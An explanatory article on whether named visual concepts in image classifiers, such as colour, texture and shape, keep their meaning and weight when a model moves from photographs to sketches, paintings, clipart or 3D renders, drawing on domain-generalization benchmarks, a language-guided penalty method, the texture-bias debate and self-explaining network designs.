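# Do learned visual concepts stay consistent when a classifier is moved from one image domain to another?

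## What are visual concepts and image domains, and what would it mean for a concept to stay consistent?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "apple" or "clock". Most image classifiers are neural networks, which turn the pixels into a long list of numbers and compute the class from that list. People can rarely tell what any one of those numbers represents. Before choosing a class, concept-based classifiers compute scores for named properties such as "red" or "round". They then compute the class from those scores, so a user can see which properties produced the decision. In this sense, a concept is a property that a model represents by a number or a vector and uses to classify images.

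An image domain is a set of images that share a style or a source, such as photographs, sketches, paintings or clipart. Developers often train a classifier mostly on images from one domain, called the source domain, and then apply it to another, called the target domain. Explanations that use concepts such as "red" and "round" are useful on the target domain only if those concepts still work there as they did on the source domain.

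*Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* (Zeng, Su and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an apple. A concept-based classifier trained on photographs learns to associate the class "apple" with red colour, waxy texture and round shape. When given a pencil sketch of an apple, which has the round shape but not the red colour or waxy texture, the classifier becomes less confident in "apple".

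Some invented numbers show how this happens. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the class from them, usually by a weighted sum:

class score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₘaₘ + b

Here each a is the score of one concept in the image, each w is the weight of that concept for the class, and b is a constant (zero in this example). The classifier outputs the class with the highest total. Suppose training on photographs has given "apple" a weight of 2 for red, 1 for waxy and 1 for round, and has given "clock" a weight of 1.5 for round and 0 for the rest. A photographed apple scores 0.9 on red, 0.8 on waxy and 0.9 on round, so "apple" gets 3.5 points and "clock" gets 1.35. A sketched apple scores 0, 0 and 0.9, so "apple" gets 0.9 points, "clock" still gets 1.35, and the classifier outputs "clock". The output is wrong even though every concept score is right, because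 the sketch is round but neither red nor waxy.

### Where concepts come from

For the oldest concept bottleneck models, people label each training image for whether each concept is present, and the network learns to predict those labels. Labeling is slow and expensive, but anyone with labeled images can check the model by computing its concept accuracy, the share of concept labels it predicts correctly.

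It takes less work to describe the concepts in words and have an image-text model score them. The usual choice is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million image-text pairs (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*). One of its two networks turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The cosine similarity of two vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) then measures how well a text fits an image.

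CLIP can classify images without further training. A user writes "a photo of a [class]" for every class and picks the class whose sentence is most similar to the image. The standard way to get probabilities is to multiply each similarity by 100, exponentiate it and divide by the sum of the exponentiated values over all classes. A lead of 0.01 in similarity therefore makes one class about 2.7 times as probable as another. For a concept score, the user replaces the class sentence with a phrase such as "red colour" and uses the similarity itself as the score. The phrases may come from people, from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, or from a large language model.

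This way, no one has to annotate images with concepts, but the scores are harder to interpret because each one measures how well a phrase fits a whole picture. A high score for "waxy" on a photo of an apple may reflect the shine on the skin, or it may reflect the presence of an apple and the tendency of texts about apples to mention waxiness.

Concepts can also be learned without a predefined list. Self-explaining networks discover their own concepts while learning to classify, and sparse autoencoders extract them from an already trained network. One such concept for the apple might respond to closed curves with a dent at the top, a shape English has no word for. People name these concepts afterwards, if at all, by looking at the images that activate them, and a name chosen from photographs may fit sketches poorly.

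### The image collections

Research on moving classifiers between domains relies on a small number of public collections.

| Collection | Domains | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch | 7 |
| Office-Home | art, clipart, product, real-world | 65 |
| DomainNet | real, clipart, infograph, painting, quickdraw, sketch | 345 |
| DomainNet, reduced version | real, clipart, painting, sketch | 126 |
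| VisDA | renders of 3D models, photographs | 12 |
| CUB-Painting | photographs of birds, paintings of birds | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 200 |

PACS has 9,991 images, Office-Home has 15,588 and the full DomainNet has 586,575. Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* that the reduced DomainNet exists because some domains and classes in the full version have unreliable labels. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

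The number and kind of classes affect which concepts matter. The seven classes of PACS are dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. An outline is enough to tell most of them apart, and random guessing gives about 14% accuracy. Telling apart the 200 bird species in CUB-Painting often depends on the colour of a wing or throat, so a domain that alters colour harms classification more than it would in PACS. CUB-Painting is also the only collection in the table built on images with concept annotations. The others label only classes, which is one reason researchers so often rely on target accuracy instead, the share of target images whose class the model predicts correctly.

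### What training may use from the target domain

A result on sketches is hard to interpret without knowing how many sketches were used in training. In domain generalization, the developer of the apple classifier trains on photographs and perhaps some paintings, but uses no sketches before the test. Domain adaptation allows some images from the target domain, often without labels, like a folder of unsorted sketches. From this folder the developer can learn that "red" almost never occurs in the new domain, but not which drawings show apples. Sometimes the developer also has a few labelled sketches, say three marked "apple" and three marked "clock", and can use them to correct the weights directly.

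In the common PACS test of domain generalization, a classifier is trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. Zeng and colleagues use a harder form with only one source domain, as in the apple example.

Some recent methods are hard to classify as either generalization or adaptation. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) adjusts a trained concept bottleneck model on unlabelled target images after deployment, without returning to the source data. Chen and colleagues tune part of CLIP's text input on each unlabelled test image and discard the change after the prediction. They call this zero-shot domain generalization, although by the definitions above it is a form of adaptation. CLIP's training data also complicates the distinction, because its 400 million images with texts almost certainly include drawings.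 A held-out sketch domain may therefore be new to the final classifier but not to CLIP.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

Saying that a concept stayed consistent can mean that it still responds to the same visual property, that it responds equally often, or that it counts the same way towards the class. One of these can be true without the others, as in the apple example.

A "red" concept scores near zero on pencil sketches, as it should, because the lines are grey. It still responds to the same property, but far less often. A "waxy" concept, by contrast, might have the same average score on sketches as on photographs only because it now responds to smooth pencil shading. Comparing averages would not reveal that its meaning had changed. Even a property that appears in both domains may look different in each. Zeng and colleagues mention deer antlers, which photographs show realistically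 and cartoons simplify or exaggerate.

"Round" can pass both tests and still have the wrong weight in a new domain. Suppose the model detects round outlines correctly in both domains, and apples are round equally often in both. On photographs, "round" needs only a modest weight because colour already separates apples from clocks. Sketches have no colour, so the classifier must rely almost entirely on shape, and the weight of 1 that suited photographs is too small. A concept bottleneck model keeps its weights fixed after training, so "round" keeps this weight on sketches. A self-explaining network computes the relevance of each concept anew for every image, so the weight may change between domains, for better or worse.

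Choi and colleagues put part of this into mathematics. They compare the distribution of concept scores in the source with that in the target, and do the same for the predictions. Their scheme has three failures:

- Superficial changes such as blur or noise ought to leave the distribution of concept scores alone. If it moves, the scoring of the concepts is at fault.
- Other changes alter the concepts themselves, as when land replaces water behind a bird. The concept scores may then move, but the predictions ought to keep their distribution. If they do not, the final layer is at fault.
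- The concept set may be incomplete, meaning that no final layer of the permitted kind could bring the predictions into line, because the list lacks something that the target domain requires.

The error on the sketched apple comes mainly from the final layer, since different weights on the same three scores would have given the right answer. If the concept list had contained only "red" and "waxy", no weights could have distinguished a sketched apple from a sketched clock.

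This scheme helps locate a fault, but matching distributions are a weak standard. A classifier that called every sketched apple a clock and every sketched clock an apple would still produce the same distribution of predictions if there were equal numbers of each. The altered "waxy" would also meet this standard. Finding out whether a concept still responds to the same property requires checking image by image.

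### How much accuracy falls

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reports how accuracy changes with the image domain. Plain training, which minimises the average error on the pooled source images, gave 93.2% accuracy on held-out photographs from PACS, 66.0% on art paintings, 51.8% on cartoons and 37.6% on sketches.

Much of that gap comes from the setup. Behnam and Wang froze ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, with the weights it had learned from ImageNet, and trained only a small add-on network on PACS. ImageNet consists of natural photographs, so the frozen part had already been trained on images like the held-out photographs, but not on images like the sketches. When they trained the whole network with photographs held out, accuracy rose only to 95.1%. They ran that comparison only for photographs, so evidence about the effect on sketches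 has to come from other work.

Fully trained networks do much better on sketches. Yeom and colleagues list 79.3% for the larger ResNet-50 with plain training, a figure from a 2021 benchmark study. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran the test and got 77.4%, while Cho, Kim and Kim got 72.7% in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2025).

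| Network | Held-out photographs (%) | Held-out sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, frozen (Behnam and Wang) | 93.2 | 37.6 |
| ResNet-50, fully trained (Yeom and colleagues) | 97.2 | 79.3 |
| ResNet-50, fully trained (*Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization*) | 94.7 | 77.4 |
| ResNet-50, fully trained (Cho and colleagues) | 96.7 | 72.7 |
| CLIP with ResNet-50, no training on PACS (Chen and colleagues) | 99.3 | 79.8 |
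| CLIP with ViT-B/16, no training on PACS (Chen and colleagues) | 99.9 | 88.3 |

The difference is more likely to come from freezing features learned from photographs than from the size of the network or from freezing in itself. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Single Domain Generalization via Lyapunov Exponent-Guided Optimization* (2025) compares seven training methods on ResNet-18, with sketch scores from about 73% to 82%. All seven add something to plain training, so the comparison is loose, but a small network can evidently score far above 37.6%. Frozen features can also work well. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), simple linear classifiers on the features of CLIP's ViT-B/16 average 96.7% over the four PACS domains.

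Each score in the leave-one-out test also comes from a different model, because each model trains on a different set of three domains. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) avoids this by testing one model on two domains. After plain training on paintings and cartoons, the model scored 99.3% on photographs and 74.2% on sketches. This gap of about 25 points seems a fairer estimate than the frozen network's 56 points.

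Results are lower and vary more when a classifier is trained on only one source domain. *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports 42.2% for a ResNet-18 trained only on photographs, apparently averaged over the other three styles, and 60.7% averaged over all four choices of source domain. *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 49.3% for the same kind of average. Cho and colleagues raised this average from 49.5% to 64.3% on ResNet-50 just by switching from one standard optimization procedure to another.

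On harder collections, CLIP's accuracy still differs between image domains. Without further training, it correctly classifies 90.7% of the real-world images in Office-Home and 68.0% of the clipart, according to *SHED* (2026). Chen and colleagues report that CLIP's accuracy is 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 47.8% on ImageNet-Sketch.

None of these networks uses named concepts, so the figures measure how hard the change of domain is but don't identify which kind of inconsistency causes the errors. Zeng and colleagues report results on CUB-Painting for a classifier that does use named concepts. Their concept bottleneck model, with human-written attributes scored by CLIP, fell from 78.5% on photographs of birds to 50.5% on paintings. An ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image features fell from 82.0% to 61.4%. The readable concepts didn't protect the bottleneck model, which lost about seven points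 more than the linear classifier.

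## Which concepts change between photographs, drawings, paintings and 3D models?

Colour, gloss and surface texture tend to change most when a classifier moves away from photographs, while outlines and parts tend to change less. The loss of accuracy also depends on how much the classifier relies on each concept, so a large change in a concept it hardly uses can have little effect.

### Measuring the change

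Zeng and colleagues compared the scores that CLIP gives a phrase on photographs with the scores it gives the same phrase on sketches. The two sets of scores lay further apart for "red color" than for "round shape". Their measure of distance was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap at all:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)], where M = ½(P + Q)

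P is the distribution on photographs, Q is the distribution on sketches and M is their average. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a concept present in a share p of the images, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The following example uses invented shares:

| Concept | Photographs | Sketches | Average | H(M) | ½[H(P) + H(Q)] | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 70% | 10% | 40% | 0.9710 | 0.6751 | about 0.30 |
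| round | 90% | 80% | 85% | 0.6098 | 0.5955 | about 0.014 |

Telling whether a random image from an equal mix of photographs and sketches is a photograph or a sketch takes one bit of information. Knowing whether the image shows something red provides 0.30 of that bit, while knowing whether it shows something round provides almost nothing.

CLIP gives graded scores instead of a yes or no, so the comparison is between distributions of scores. A large divergence can come from the drawings themselves or from the way CLIP scores drawings. For example, if CLIP scored every phrase slightly lower on sketches, the divergence for "round" would rise even if the drawn apples were as round as the photographed ones.

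### Finding the changing concepts from text alone

Computing this divergence takes images from both domains, which a developer may not have. Zeng and colleagues replace the images with sentences. They take CLIP's vector for "a sketch of an apple" and subtract its vector for "a photo of an apple". Both sentences mention the apple, so the difference should mostly represent the change of style:

Δt = E("a sketch of an apple") − E("a photo of an apple")

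They then take the inner product of Δt with the vector of each concept phrase. A high value marks the concept as specific to one domain. For apples, "shiny, waxy surface texture" got a high value and "leaf around the stem" a lower one.

The sign of these values is puzzling. Sketches have less shine than photographs, so the phrase about shine should point away from the sketch direction and get a negative value. The method later takes absolute values, so reversing every sign would not affect it, but reversing the sign for only some concepts would.

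The method also assumes that a difference between two sentences resembles the difference between two sets of images. To check this, the researchers averaged CLIP's image vectors for each class in each domain, subtracted one average from the other, and had a captioning program search for the text that best matched the result. For sketches and sculptures, the captions were mainly style words such as "sketch" and "sculpture" and background words such as "white". For clipart, common words included "cartoon", "character" and "illustration". The similarity exceeded 0.9, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the program was searching for the most similar text. Some captions barely make sense, such as "a line sketch drawing done in black outline late", but their vocabulary fits the domains. The word "white" also suggests that backgrounds change between domains, so a concept such as "stands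 in tall grass" may disappear from a drawing even if the animal looks the same.

### Making the classifier ignore the change

Knowing which concepts change is useful only if the classifier can stop depending on them. The method, which its developers call LanCE, adds a penalty during training on photographs. The derivation starts by splitting the concept scores of an image into a part that all domains share and a part that belongs to one domain:

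a = a_shared + a_specific

The class scores are the concept scores multiplied by a table of weights W, which has one row for each class:

Wa = Wa_shared + Wa_specific

The domain has no effect on the class scores if the last term is zero:

Wa_specific = 0

In geometric terms, the weights of every class must be orthogonal (at right angles) to the domain-specific part.

Nobody can observe a_specific directly, so the method estimates it from text. CLIP's score for concept i is the inner product of the image vector v and the concept vector tᵢ. If drawing an object instead of photographing it moves its image vector from v to v + Δt, the score changes from v·tᵢ to v·tᵢ + Δt·tᵢ. (This ignores a small correction for rescaling the vectors to length 1.) The estimated change over all m concepts is therefore

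s = (Δt·t₁, Δt·t₂, …, Δt·tₘ)

Requiring Ws to be exactly zero for every style and every class would leave the classifier little freedom. Zeng and colleagues instead add the average size of Ws to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss + λ × average of |Ws(p, y)| over all styles p and classes y

They set λ to 1 and asked GPT-3.5, a large language model, for 200 styles. The list includes "painting", "clipart", "stained glass" and "LEGO model".

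In the apple example from the previous section, the scores for red, waxy and round fell from 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 on the photograph to 0, 0 and 0.9 on the sketch, so s is (−0.9, −0.8, 0). With weights of 2, 1 and 1, the points for "apple" change by 2 × (−0.9) + 1 × (−0.8) = −2.6. The points for "clock" do not change, because red and waxy have no weight for "clock". Training can reduce the penalty by moving weight from "red" and "waxy" to a concept that is still visible in sketches, such as "leaf around the stem".

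It can also reduce the penalty while keeping colour. If "apple" had a weight of 0.8 for red and −0.9 for waxy, the two changes would cancel out (−0.72 + 0.72 = 0). The classifier would still use redness and list it in its explanations. Such cancellation gets harder as styles and classes are added, because the same weights must balance many changes at once.

The weights moved towards shared concepts, though not completely. Three people rated the ten most heavily weighted concepts of classes in DomainNet. They judged 64% of these concepts to hold across domains without the penalty and 82% with it. For "bat", the five heaviest concepts without the penalty included "glossy shine on wing membranes" and "wing translucency". With the penalty, "clawed feet for hanging" and "small, rodent-like body shape" replaced them, but "membrane texture on wings" stayed in the top five.

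### How much accuracy the penalty recovers

The main tests used CUB-Painting and three new collections, each with 50 classes. AwA2-clipart pairs photographs of animals with clipart, LADA-Sculpture pairs them with sculptures, and LADV-3D pairs photographs of vehicles with 3D renders. The table shows results for LaBo, a concept bottleneck model whose concept phrases come from a large language model. The last column shows results for CLIP used zero-shot (without further training). Each cell gives accuracy on photographs, then on the new domain.

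| Collection | LaBo (%) | LaBo with penalty (%) | CLIP zero-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-Painting | 81.91 / 56.24 | 82.34 / 59.60 | 62.21 / 52.77 |
| AwA2-clipart | 97.14 / 84.15 | 97.26 / 87.66 | 95.70 / 90.26 |
| LADA-Sculpture | 97.41 / 74.56 | 98.12 / 80.00 | 91.26 / 82.05 |
| LADV-3D | 99.90 / 63.17 | 99.93 / 68.01 | 71.82 / 66.29 |

The penalty improved results by 3.4 to 5.4 points on the new domains without lowering them on photographs. CLIP's two networks stay frozen, so every image has the same concept scores with and without the penalty. The gains must therefore come from how the classifier uses its concepts. In the apple example, the penalty can make "red" count for less, but it can't make CLIP better at recognising a drawn leaf.

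The penalty closed only 13% to 27% of the gap between photographs and the new domain. The rest could come from weights that are still wrong, concepts missing from the list, or faulty detection. Telling these causes apart requires a check against concept labels.

Zero-shot CLIP beat LaBo on clipart and sculptures even after the penalty, so CLIP's image vectors held information about those classes that the trained classifier did not use. An ordinary linear classifier fitted to these vectors uses no named concepts, yet it loses a similar amount of accuracy. On AwA2-clipart, it scored 97.11% on photographs and 86.75% on clipart, compared with 90.26% on clipart for zero-shot CLIP. Fitting any classifier to photographs seems to make it rely on features that work mainly on photographs. Zero-shot CLIP skips this step, and drawings in its training data may also help. However, it is not a general solution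 because it is much worse at recognising photographed birds and vehicles.

The penalty also helped models that took their concepts from other sources. With human-written attributes, accuracy on the bird paintings rose from 50.54% to 55.53%, and with phrases from ConceptNet it rose from 54.41% to 57.50%. With a smaller version of CLIP, accuracy on the new domain improved in eleven of twelve comparisons. The exception was the ConceptNet model on AwA2-clipart, which fell from 71.78% to 69.11%.

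The training used no images from the new domains, but the list of 200 styles includes "painting", "clipart", "sculpture" and "3D model". Zeng and colleagues tested how much this matters by removing the styles related to each test. LaBo then scored 57.60% on paintings, 85.50% on clipart, 77.70% on sculptures and 65.46% on renders. It kept between 38% and 58% of the gain, so the penalty works to some extent without the related styles in the list, though considerably better with them.

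On DomainNet, the penalty helped more with some kinds of drawing than others. After training on photographs, LaBo with the penalty gained 4.6 points on infographics, about 2.7 on both paintings and sketches, and 1.3 on clipart. On the quickdraw domain, which consists of hasty doodles, accuracy rose only from 16.58% to 17.27%. Many doodles are just a few lines, so CLIP's scores for concepts such as "arching, fan-like fronds" may carry too little information for any weights to help.

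### Why a list of shared concepts was not enough

Zeng and colleagues tried the simpler approach of leaving concepts like "red" and "waxy" off the list from the start, by asking the language model only for concepts that hold in every domain. The resulting classifiers did well in some cases, such as when trained on the photographs or the sketches of PACS, but did not improve consistently across source domains. Results also varied considerably with the wording of the request.

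The researchers explain that shared concepts can look different in each domain, as deer antlers do in photographs and cartoons. CLIP's score for "antlers" can therefore change even when both images contain them. A list can only include or exclude a concept, whereas the penalty depends on how much the concept's score changes with style. If the score for "antlers" changes a little, a heavy weight on it adds only a small penalty.

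Another problem with a fixed list is that a concept can be shared by one pair of domains but not another. Pencil sketches remove colour, but most paintings keep it. When the penalty was applied to bird classification, the most heavily weighted concepts for one sparrow still included "brown streaked head" and "back that is brownish". Excluding colour from the bird classifier would have discarded information that is useful for classifying paintings.

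Parts may also keep their arrangement when their appearance changes. *CRISP* (2026) bases a domain generalization method on this idea. Its concept layer produces a heatmap for each part and uses it to compute the part's position and a description of its appearance. A cartoonist who reduces antlers to two forks still draws them on top of the head, so position may carry over better than appearance.

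### Shape and surface in synthetic scenes

The concept of antlers is hard to study across photographs and cartoons because the two differ in so many ways at once. Synthetic scenes allow more control. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) trained a network that divides a scene into objects and predicts the shape, colour, size and material of each one. They moved it between pairs of image collections and tested it with no further training, with a new final layer on frozen features, and with the whole network fine-tuned on the new domain.

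CLEVR consists of 3D renders of simple solids such as spheres, cubes and cylinders. One of its variants shows flat 2D scenes, and another, CLEVR-Tex, covers the objects with varied textures. Each dSprites image shows one flat shape, and each 3DShapes image shows one solid.

| Source → target | Result after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| CLEVR → flat CLEVR | collapse |
| flat CLEVR → CLEVR | shape and size clearly separated, colour partly mixed |
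| dSprites → 3DShapes | about 99% accuracy on shape |
| 3DShapes → dSprites | shapes well separated |
| CLEVR → CLEVR-Tex | 91% on shape, 98.5% on size, 22% on colour |
| CLEVR-Tex → CLEVR | about 90% on all concepts |

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the collapse in the first row to an encoder that had specialised in 3D cues such as shading, which flat scenes lack. If they are right, the network's concept of a sphere was closer to "something that fades smoothly from light to dark" than to "something with a round outline". A network trained on flat scenes has no shading to use, so it has to rely on outlines, which 3D scenes also have. The names "shape" and "surface" describe properties of objects, not the visual cues a network uses to detect them, and a network may detect shape from the surface.

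The successful direction of transfer is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. Training a new final layer on the frozen flat-scene features did not work, so the concept of shape did not carry over unchanged. Transfer succeeded only after fine-tuning changed the network itself. This shows that flat scenes gave the network a useful starting point, but not that its concept of "sphere" responded to the same thing in both domains.

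The transfer from 3DShapes to dSprites worked after fine-tuning, so a move from 3D to 2D does not always fail either. One possible reason for the difference is that CLEVR scenes contain up to ten objects, so the network must also separate the objects, and it may need shading for that too.

Colour was the hardest concept to learn even without a change of domain. When the researchers labelled only 1% of the CLEVR images, a network trained and tested on CLEVR reached 88.1% on size and 71.4% on shape, but only 21.8% on colour. With labels for all images, colour reached 91.4%. The 22% figure for colour on textured objects may therefore partly reflect how many labels colour requires. A patterned surface can also have several colours at once. Still, transfer from textured to plain objects worked for colour too, which suggests that a network learns surface properties better from varied surfaces.

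### The debate about texture bias

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) found the same asymmetry between varied and ordinary surfaces in an older experiment with photographs, reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They replaced the textures of ImageNet photographs with the styles of randomly chosen paintings. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had the right class among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the right class in its top five for 16.4% of the stylised images.

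The paper became famous for another test, which put shape and texture in conflict. The researchers used a style-transfer program to make images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They then counted how often people and networks answered "cat" or "elephant", ignoring all other answers. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these cases and an ordinary ResNet-50 in 22.1%. After training on stylised images, ResNet-50 chose the shape in 81%. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers, recognise photographs mainly by texture. That would be a simple explanation for poor results on sketches.

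Later work has cast doubt on the test. The texture in these images also covers the background, which gives it more area than the shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the background texture increases ordinary networks' apparent preference for shape by about as much as training on stylised images had seemed to. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, showed that people often disagree about which texture the conflict images contain. They built cleaner images that show either a shape or a texture, from classes that people can recognise by one or the other. ResNet-50's texture preference on these images was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 on the original images. Versions of CLIP and DINOv2, a large network trained on images without text, preferred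 shape.

A network that follows texture when it conflicts with shape might still recognise ordinary photographs by shape. To test how much networks need each cue, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time from photographs of 16 broad categories, such as bears and bicycles. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, weakened texture with a smoothing filter, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained after each change.

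| | Shape disrupted, 3 × 3 grid (%) | Shape disrupted, 6 × 6 grid (%) | Texture smoothed (%) | Colour removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mostly on local shape, the contours of small parts. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that shuffling an image's 36 pieces may simply damage it more than smoothing does. They measured how well simple, hand-designed image features could still separate the categories after each kind of damage, and compared networks at equal levels of separability. They also used blur to suppress texture and smooth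 warping to suppress shape. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

The dispute is partly about what the operations remove, since blur also softens the contours of small parts. Both results fit a network that depends on fine local detail, whatever that detail is called. They are also compatible with the collapse in the flat CLEVR scenes, which lacked the shading the network apparently relied on.

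Studies agree more about colour. Greyscale conversion did the least damage to all ten networks that Jiang and colleagues tested, and convolutional networks kept 91.5% of their accuracy on average. Red changes greatly between photographs and sketches, but the harm depends on how much weight a class gives it. Losing red did a lot of harm in the apple example, but few people or networks need colour to tell a bear from a bicycle. Colour matters more where classes share an outline. When Burgert and colleagues repeated their tests on medical images, such as photographs of skin and blood cells, removing colour caused a substantial loss in most collections.

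## How can a network discover concepts that two image domains share?

Zeng and colleagues' penalty does not change the concept scores. When a network learns its own concepts, training can include drawings and can change what each concept responds to. Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024), in *A Self-explaining Neural Architecture for Generalizable Concept Learning*, train a network this way so that its concepts also work in a second domain, the target domain. They call this goal concept interoperability and measure it by accuracy in the target domain. Their method extends the earlier self-explaining network.

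### The self-explaining network

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, started from linear regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. People can read such a model because each weight shows how much its input contributes. For images, however, the inputs are single pixels, which mean little on their own. The self-explaining network therefore replaces the pixels with a small number of concept scores, which a network called the concept encoder computes. A separate network computes the weights, called relevance scores, anew for every image. An aggregator then combines the two, usually by adding up their products:

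f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here x is the image, hᵢ(x) is the score of concept i and θᵢ(x) is its relevance. Each concept has a relevance score for each class, so the sum gives one total per class.

In the apple example, a self-explaining network could replace the fixed weight of 1 for "round" with a relevance of 1 on a photograph and 4 on a sketch. The sketched apple, with a roundness of 0.9, would then get 3.6 points.

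The same freedom could make the explanations worthless. If the relevance scores could change completely between two almost identical images, the relevance network could do all the classifying by itself, whatever the concepts were. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a stability penalty:

stability penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

The gradient ∇f(x) describes how a class total changes when the pixels change slightly, and Jₕ(x) describes how the concept scores change. When the aggregator is a plain sum, the product rule splits the gradient into two parts:

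∇f(x) = θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x) + h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x)

The penalty is therefore the size of h(x)ᵀJ_θ(x), the part of the change that comes from changes in the relevance scores. If the relevance scores are constant near an image, the penalty is zero and the network behaves there like a linear model with fixed weights.

To learn the concepts, the researchers make the encoder one half of an autoencoder. The other half, the decoder, has to rebuild the image from the concept scores, so the scores must retain information about the image. A sparsity term keeps most scores near zero, so that a few concepts suffice for each image. People then interpret a concept by looking at the training images that score highest on it. Training minimises

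loss = classification loss + λ × stability penalty + ξ × reconstruction loss

On handwritten digits, the network classified about 99% of test images correctly, and one of its concepts responded to the diagonal strokes common in sevens. On CIFAR10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, the concepts mostly captured dominant colours and patterns such as stripes. The network once misclassified a deer as a ship, and its explanation was based on the blue background. Concepts like these are unlikely to work well on drawings.

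### Why these concepts need not carry over

If all the training images are photographs, no part of the loss depends on how the concepts behave on sketches. Adding sketches to the training set does not ensure that concepts behave the same way in both domains, because the classification loss depends only on each class's total score, which sums every concept's score multiplied by its relevance. If a concept scores 0.9 on a photographed apple with a relevance of 2, and 0.3 on a sketched apple with a relevance of 6, it contributes 1.8 points both times, and the loss is the same as if the concept had behaved identically. A network could use one concept for redness in photographs and for dented outlines in sketches, with different relevance scores for each.

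The reconstruction loss can make the problem worse. The decoder needs information about style to redraw a pencil sketch, so training favours concept scores that carry it. The stability penalty doesn't help, because it compares an image with slight variations of itself, and a sketch differs from a photograph by much more than that. The penalty also constrains only the relevance scores, not the concepts.

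Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this last gap within a single domain. They searched for small pixel changes that would give a handwritten 9 the concept scores of a 2 while the network still answered "9". Across the test set, the altered digits were typically closer in concept scores to some image of a different digit than unaltered digits were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. The relevance scores barely changed. An attacker has to search for such changes, so the result doesn't show how often a change of style has the same effect. It does show that a network's output can stay correct and stable while its concepts change greatly.

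### The five networks

Sinha and colleagues keep the encoder, the decoder, the relevance scores and the aggregator, and add a selection network.

| Network | Task |
|---|---|
| F, encoder | turns the image into concept scores |
| G, decoder | rebuilds the image from the concept scores |
| H, relevance network | gives each concept a relevance score for this image |
| T, selection network | predicts the class from the concept scores alone |
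| A, aggregator | predicts the class from the concept scores multiplied by their relevance scores |

For pictures of objects, F and H are both ResNet-34 networks that start from weights learned on ImageNet. A has two layers and T has three. The prediction is a weighted sum of what A and T produce:

ŷ = ω₁ · A(F(x) ⊙ H(x)) + ω₂ · T(F(x))

The symbol ⊙ means that each concept score is multiplied by its own relevance score. For objects, the weight on A (ω₁) is 0.8 and the weight on T (ω₂) is 0.2. If A scores "alarm clock" at 2.0 and "bed" at 1.0, while T scores them at 0.5 and 2.5, then "alarm clock" wins by 1.7 to 1.3. For digits, both weights are 0.5, and with the same scores "bed" would win by 1.75 to 1.25.

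The selection network is meant to favour the concepts that matter most for the prediction, but it doesn't switch any concept off. It is a second classifier that does not use relevance scores, so training it pushes F to produce concept scores that identify the class without H.

These changes make the explanations harder to read than in the original design. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola required an aggregator that keeps each concept's contribution separate, such as a sum, but a two-layer network can mix the contributions. H also gives each concept a single relevance score instead of one per class, so a high score for "round" does not show which class roundness supports. A fifth of the prediction for objects comes through T, which does not use the relevance scores.

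The encoder and decoder minimise

L_rec = L(x, G(F(x))) + λ|F(x)|₁

where L is the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones, and |F(x)|₁ is the sum of the absolute concept scores. This sum is the sparsity term, and its weight λ is only 0.00001. Adding the usual classification loss gives the basic objective, L_CE = L_rec + L(y, ŷ).

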